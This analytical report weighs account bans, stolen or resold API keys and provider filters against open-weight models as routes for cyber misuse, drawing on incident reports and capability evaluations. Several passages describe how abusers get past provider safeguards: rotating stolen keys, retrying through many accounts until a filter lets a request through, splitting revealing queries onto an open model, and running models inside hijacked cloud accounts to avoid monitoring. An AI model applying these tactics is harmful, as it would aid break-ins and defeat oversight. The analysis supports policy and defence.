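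Those are the prices that Z.ai and DeepSeek charge for running their own models, so anyone who pays them is again sending requests that a company can read. Avoiding this takes powerful hardware. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports running the model on Nvidia's data-centre processors, which most people would have to rent. The research organisation Epoch AI reported in August 2025, in a finding listed in its *Open-weight models*, that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year or less. A banned user who wants complete privacy at home may therefore have to accept a model about a year behind the best.

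### Why the gap may be small

Stolen access can last long enough for a serious campaign. Anthropic describes a politically motivated hacker, apparently working alone, who used only stolen keys for a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The hacker wrote a program that found exposed keys, tested them and switched between them, so that the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. At least 14 of the 42 organisations the hacker was tracking suffered break-ins, and one lost about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

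Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding a ransom, stole an AI key during a break-in and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. When they found AI keys on a victim's systems, they moved their own work onto those keys. Each successful attack could therefore supply the access for the next one at no extra cost.

Some attacks also finish before a provider could reasonably be expected to act. Anthropic reports break-ins that took two to three hours. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, the campaign that stole thousands of credentials in under six hours began after the attacker had compromised an organisation's cloud systems.

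Suppose a stolen key lasts 24 hours on average (an invented figure) and is equally likely to fail at any moment. The chance that it keeps working through a job of *T* hours is e^(−*T*/24). A three-hour job has an 88% chance of finishing on one key, a six-hour job has a 78% chance, and a week-long job has less than one chance in 1,000.

For longer jobs, the time needed to find a replacement matters more:

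share of time with access = average life of a key ÷ (average life of a key + time to replace it)

If a key lasts 24 hours and the user needs one hour to replace it, the user has access 96% of the time. If replacing it takes 24 hours, the figure falls to 50%. A relay with a large pool can reduce its customers' waiting time to almost nothing.

An interruption also sets users back less when their AI agents keep notes outside the model. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group, probably based in Changsha, whose AI agents saved target lists, stolen credentials and instructions between sessions. If Anthropic closed one account, an agent on another could in principle continue from the same notes.

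On this evidence, account bans do little to hinder a capable hacker. One person had reliable enough access through stolen keys to break into 14 organisations, and publishing the weights would mainly have saved that person the trouble of finding keys.

### Why the gap may be large

But the hacker's requests all went to Anthropic, which could filter them, study them and improve its safeguards. A new filter, like the one that blocked the Fable 5 jailbreak, also applies to every relay's customers at once. Z.ai can't do the same for copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded.

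Anthropic found malicious hacking on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026, but none on Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards against it. This suggests that people with illicit access didn't simply get the full abilities of Anthropic's best models. However, Fable 5 had been available for only about two months by the end of August, and its classifiers pass suspicious requests to an Opus model, so some of the Opus cases may have begun as attempts to use Fable. Anthropic could also have missed some misuse.

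Stolen keys also don't give access to every model. A Russian-speaking criminal tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing its keys, then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. The criminal tried more than a dozen ways to access a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released, but according to Anthropic, every attempt failed.

Providers of closed models also have logs that can help investigators. Anthropic worked out that two members of the Changsha group were undergraduates at a university in Hunan and that one was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. It also traced a Russian espionage operation that had targeted more than 20 organisations, and published details of the malware and one operator's online alias. If these groups had run open models on their own machines, investigators would have had to rely mostly on traces left in the victims' networks.

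The logs may contain less information about someone using another customer's key. Anthropic's only published description of the hacker who used stolen keys for a month is that they speak French, although it may know more. An investigation that begins after 14 break-ins also doesn't undo them.

Bans and key revocations leave a fairly small gap between revocable access and open weights, because banned users can replace their accounts. Filters and updates can leave a large gap, because they apply to new accounts too. For someone with a few hours of work to do, stolen access to a closed model is nearly as useful as the weights if the model's filters are weak, but far less useful if they reliably block that work.

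### How far behind are open models?

A user banned from closed models can run an open one instead, so the practical value of a ban depends partly on how much better the closed models are.

The newest estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind on December 3. Such estimates measure the time between when a closed model reaches a given score and when an open model matches it. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of about three months. In May 2026, it estimated four months, or 8 points on its index of overall ability, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

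Open models seem to be further behind in hacking. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. In CAISI's separate cybersecurity tests, GLM-5.2 performed similarly to Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The research groups use different tests, so the higher October figure doesn't necessarily mean the gap is growing again.

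The gap may grow, however. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of restrictions on advanced chips and better defences against distillation. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, though a recent change in the index's method slightly hurt Chinese models.

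A gap of 18 points can be consistent with Raschka's 93-day lag, because the lag only measures how long ago a closed model reached the same level. If closed models have just made a big jump, an open model can match the best closed model from a few months ago and still be far behind today's.

The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 benchmarks, that open models lag by four to six months when the questions are public but eight to ten months when they are private. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. For example, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test.

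The gap is especially clear in long attacks. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the newest closed models. TechInformed reports that in a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The later steps are harder, so these figures understate the difference. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap more to Kimi K3's lower reliability over long operations than to gaps in its security knowledge.

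But the institutes also concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had directed it to and given it network access. Many small businesses have systems like this.

### What does access add to what is already available?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a test of "marginal risk", meaning the risk that open models add to what people could already do with existing technology or closed models. Their test has six steps:

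1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The researchers applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. They also warned against assuming that a closed model is safer without checking how well its safeguards work. Stolen and resold access supports that warning, because a fair comparison with open weights must account for how abusers actually reach closed models, including ways the provider didn't intend.

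For a banned user, there are two differences to measure:

added by regaining access = what the user can do with stolen or resold access − what the user can do with open models

added by publishing the weights = what the user can do with the published weights − what the user can do with stolen or resold access

The first difference measures how much a ban could achieve if it kept the user out for good, and the second measures how much protection remains when bans fail.

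CAISI's results for building software exploits, which turn a known flaw into a working attack, help show how revocable access and open weights can differ. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. CAISI tested versions of the Claude models with their external filters switched off, so their scores are closer to what someone could do if the weights were published than to what a thief could do with a stolen key.

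CAISI didn't measure how much the filters would lower a thief's score with Opus 4.8, but suppose for illustration that they halved it. The thief would score about 19%, slightly worse than with GLM-5.2, so regaining access to Opus 4.8 would add nothing to this kind of work. Publishing the weights would raise the score to 38.1%. If the filters were ineffective, the thief would already score 38.1% with stolen access, and publishing the weights would add little except privacy and permanent access.

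GLM-5.2's own safeguards would do little to stop a banned user. In CAISI's tests, it refused most openly malicious questions but none of the ten exploit-building tasks. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking a few more times.

The second step of the test, existing risk, looks different now than in 2024. Kapoor and colleagues then knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to find software flaws automatically, and they judged the added risk low. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Researchers ran this test, but a criminal could download the same model, and a ban from Claude wouldn't take this ability away.

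Open models can also help defenders, which matters for the fifth step. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence against one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. That objection seems right for the Firefox example, where the attacker only needs to be faster than the next update.

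Kapoor and colleagues found as early as 2024 that open models considerably increased the risk of people making sexual images of real people without their consent. People could adapt an open image model to a particular person and run it on a laptop or phone. Yet users of the Storm-2139 service still used stolen keys to get past DALL-E's filters. They may have preferred the quality of DALL-E's images or found the service easier to use. A permanent ban from DALL-E would have inconvenienced them, but they could still have made such images with open models.

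### A petty criminal and an organised gang

A petty criminal who wants convincing scam messages gains little from using the newest closed model instead of an open one. On a test of graduate-level science questions, CAISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and the closed Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. Writing a fake message from a bank should be much easier than answering those questions. Banning users and keeping the best model's weights private therefore do little to prevent this kind of crime, except by discouraging people who won't look for an alternative.

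Buying illicit access is also risky for someone with little technical skill. Anthropic reports that one Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The group's software also stole customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. A petty criminal might be better off paying a legitimate host for an open model.

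An organised gang has more use for a strong closed model. The people linked to ShinyHunters handled many victims at once, and one of them extracted data belonging to roughly 200 customers of a single software company. AI agents did nearly all the work. Irregular sees the clearest advantage for closed models in long tasks like these, so permanently losing access to Claude would have been a real setback.

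But a ban hardly affects a gang that steals keys as part of its normal business. Filters are the more important obstacle, and they evidently weren't strong enough on the models these criminals used. If better filters made Claude useless for break-ins, the gang could switch to an open model, which would set it back several months in AI progress. It might then attack fewer companies, or choose weaker ones.

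The switch would also hide the gang's requests from Anthropic, which could then no longer use them to warn victims or the authorities.

### State agencies and UNC6508

Secrecy matters much more to a spy agency, which may care more about hiding what it is looking for than about using the best model. That may explain why the suspected Chinese spies mentioned earlier ran an open-weight model inside hijacked cloud accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which reported its suspicion in September 2026, calls them UNC6508.

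UNC6508 has targeted academic, medical and military research organisations in North America, and also looks for unpublished AI research. eSecurity Planet reports that Google traced its attacks back to 2023. In one earlier case, the group installed malware on a system for managing medical research data and kept its access through several software upgrades. It later used an administrator's account to forward selected emails to itself. Some of its intrusions went unnoticed for more than a year.

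Running the model there gave the group free computing power and avoided some of the monitoring that commercial AI services carry out. It is hard to tell which benefit mattered more. Avoiding monitoring is a plausible motive, because if the group had only wanted free AI, it could have looked for API keys on its victims' systems, as the ShinyHunters criminals did, and used a better model without installing one. But the group may not have found any keys, or may have wanted to process stolen files without moving them out of the victim's cloud.

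The evidence is also thin, because Google described this as a suspicion about one group. China's embassy rejected the hacking allegations, according to The National CIO Review's *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks*. If Google is right, at least one capable group chose a weaker model so that a provider couldn't see what it was doing.

UNC6508 could still be detected after escaping the provider, because an AI model uses a lot of computing power, which the victim or its cloud company could notice. Detection then depends on how well the victim monitors its own systems, and a research institute that regularly runs large calculations may overlook the extra use.

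Other state-linked groups have accepted the risk of using closed models. The Russian espionage group that Anthropic exposed used Claude to build phishing sites, alter malware that security products had detected, and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Anthropic's account is consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. Even a group with those resources evidently thought Claude was worth the risk, though using it led to Anthropic publishing the group's methods.

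A state agency can also combine open and closed models. Deepwatch, a security company, describes suspected Chinese state hackers who used DeepSeek's open V4-Pro for planning and reasoning and Anthropic's Claude Code to carry out commands. Their targets included US government bodies. An agency could ask an open model its most revealing questions and send a closed model only the steps that look like ordinary programming. Deepwatch doesn't establish that the hackers used both for this reason.

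For a state agency, stolen access to a closed model is a poor substitute for the model's weights, because the agency can't use that access in secret. Publishing the weights would give the agency both the best abilities and privacy. An account ban matters much less, since the agency can afford new accounts and already has open models.

### An operator with unlimited money

Someone who runs thousands of AI agents at once and doesn't care what they cost can buy any number of accounts and pay people to pass identity checks. They can replace every account as soon as a provider closes it, so a ban only delays them briefly.

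With enough money, an operator can also keep retrying. In the earlier invented example, each harmful request that got through used up 33 accounts on average. A job that needed ten such requests would take 1,000 attempts and 330 accounts on average. At $200 each, the accounts would cost $66,000, which might bankrupt a petty criminal but wouldn't matter to this operator.

If the filter always blocks one necessary step, however, more accounts won't help. The operator can pay experts to search for a new jailbreak, but any they found would work only until the provider blocked it. The provider could also study the 990 failed attempts in the example.

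The operator also can't buy the weights of Claude or GPT from a reseller, because the reseller doesn't have them. The operator would have to steal them from the developer or bribe an insider. The operator could instead distil some of the model's skills or pay to train a new model, but neither would produce an exact copy.

The most practical choice may be to use closed models for everything their filters allow and an open model for the rest. The filters would still stop the closed model from doing the harmful step, but how much that protected anyone would depend on whether the open model could do that step instead.

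Spending more money can partly make up for a weaker model, too. If an open model succeeds at a difficult step only once in 100 independent attempts, running 100 copies at the same time gives about a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. At AISI's estimated price of $46 for a long run of GLM-5.2, those 100 runs would cost $4,600. Extra copies won't help if the model can't do the step at all. In a real company network, dozens of failed attacks could also alert the security staff, whereas AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders.
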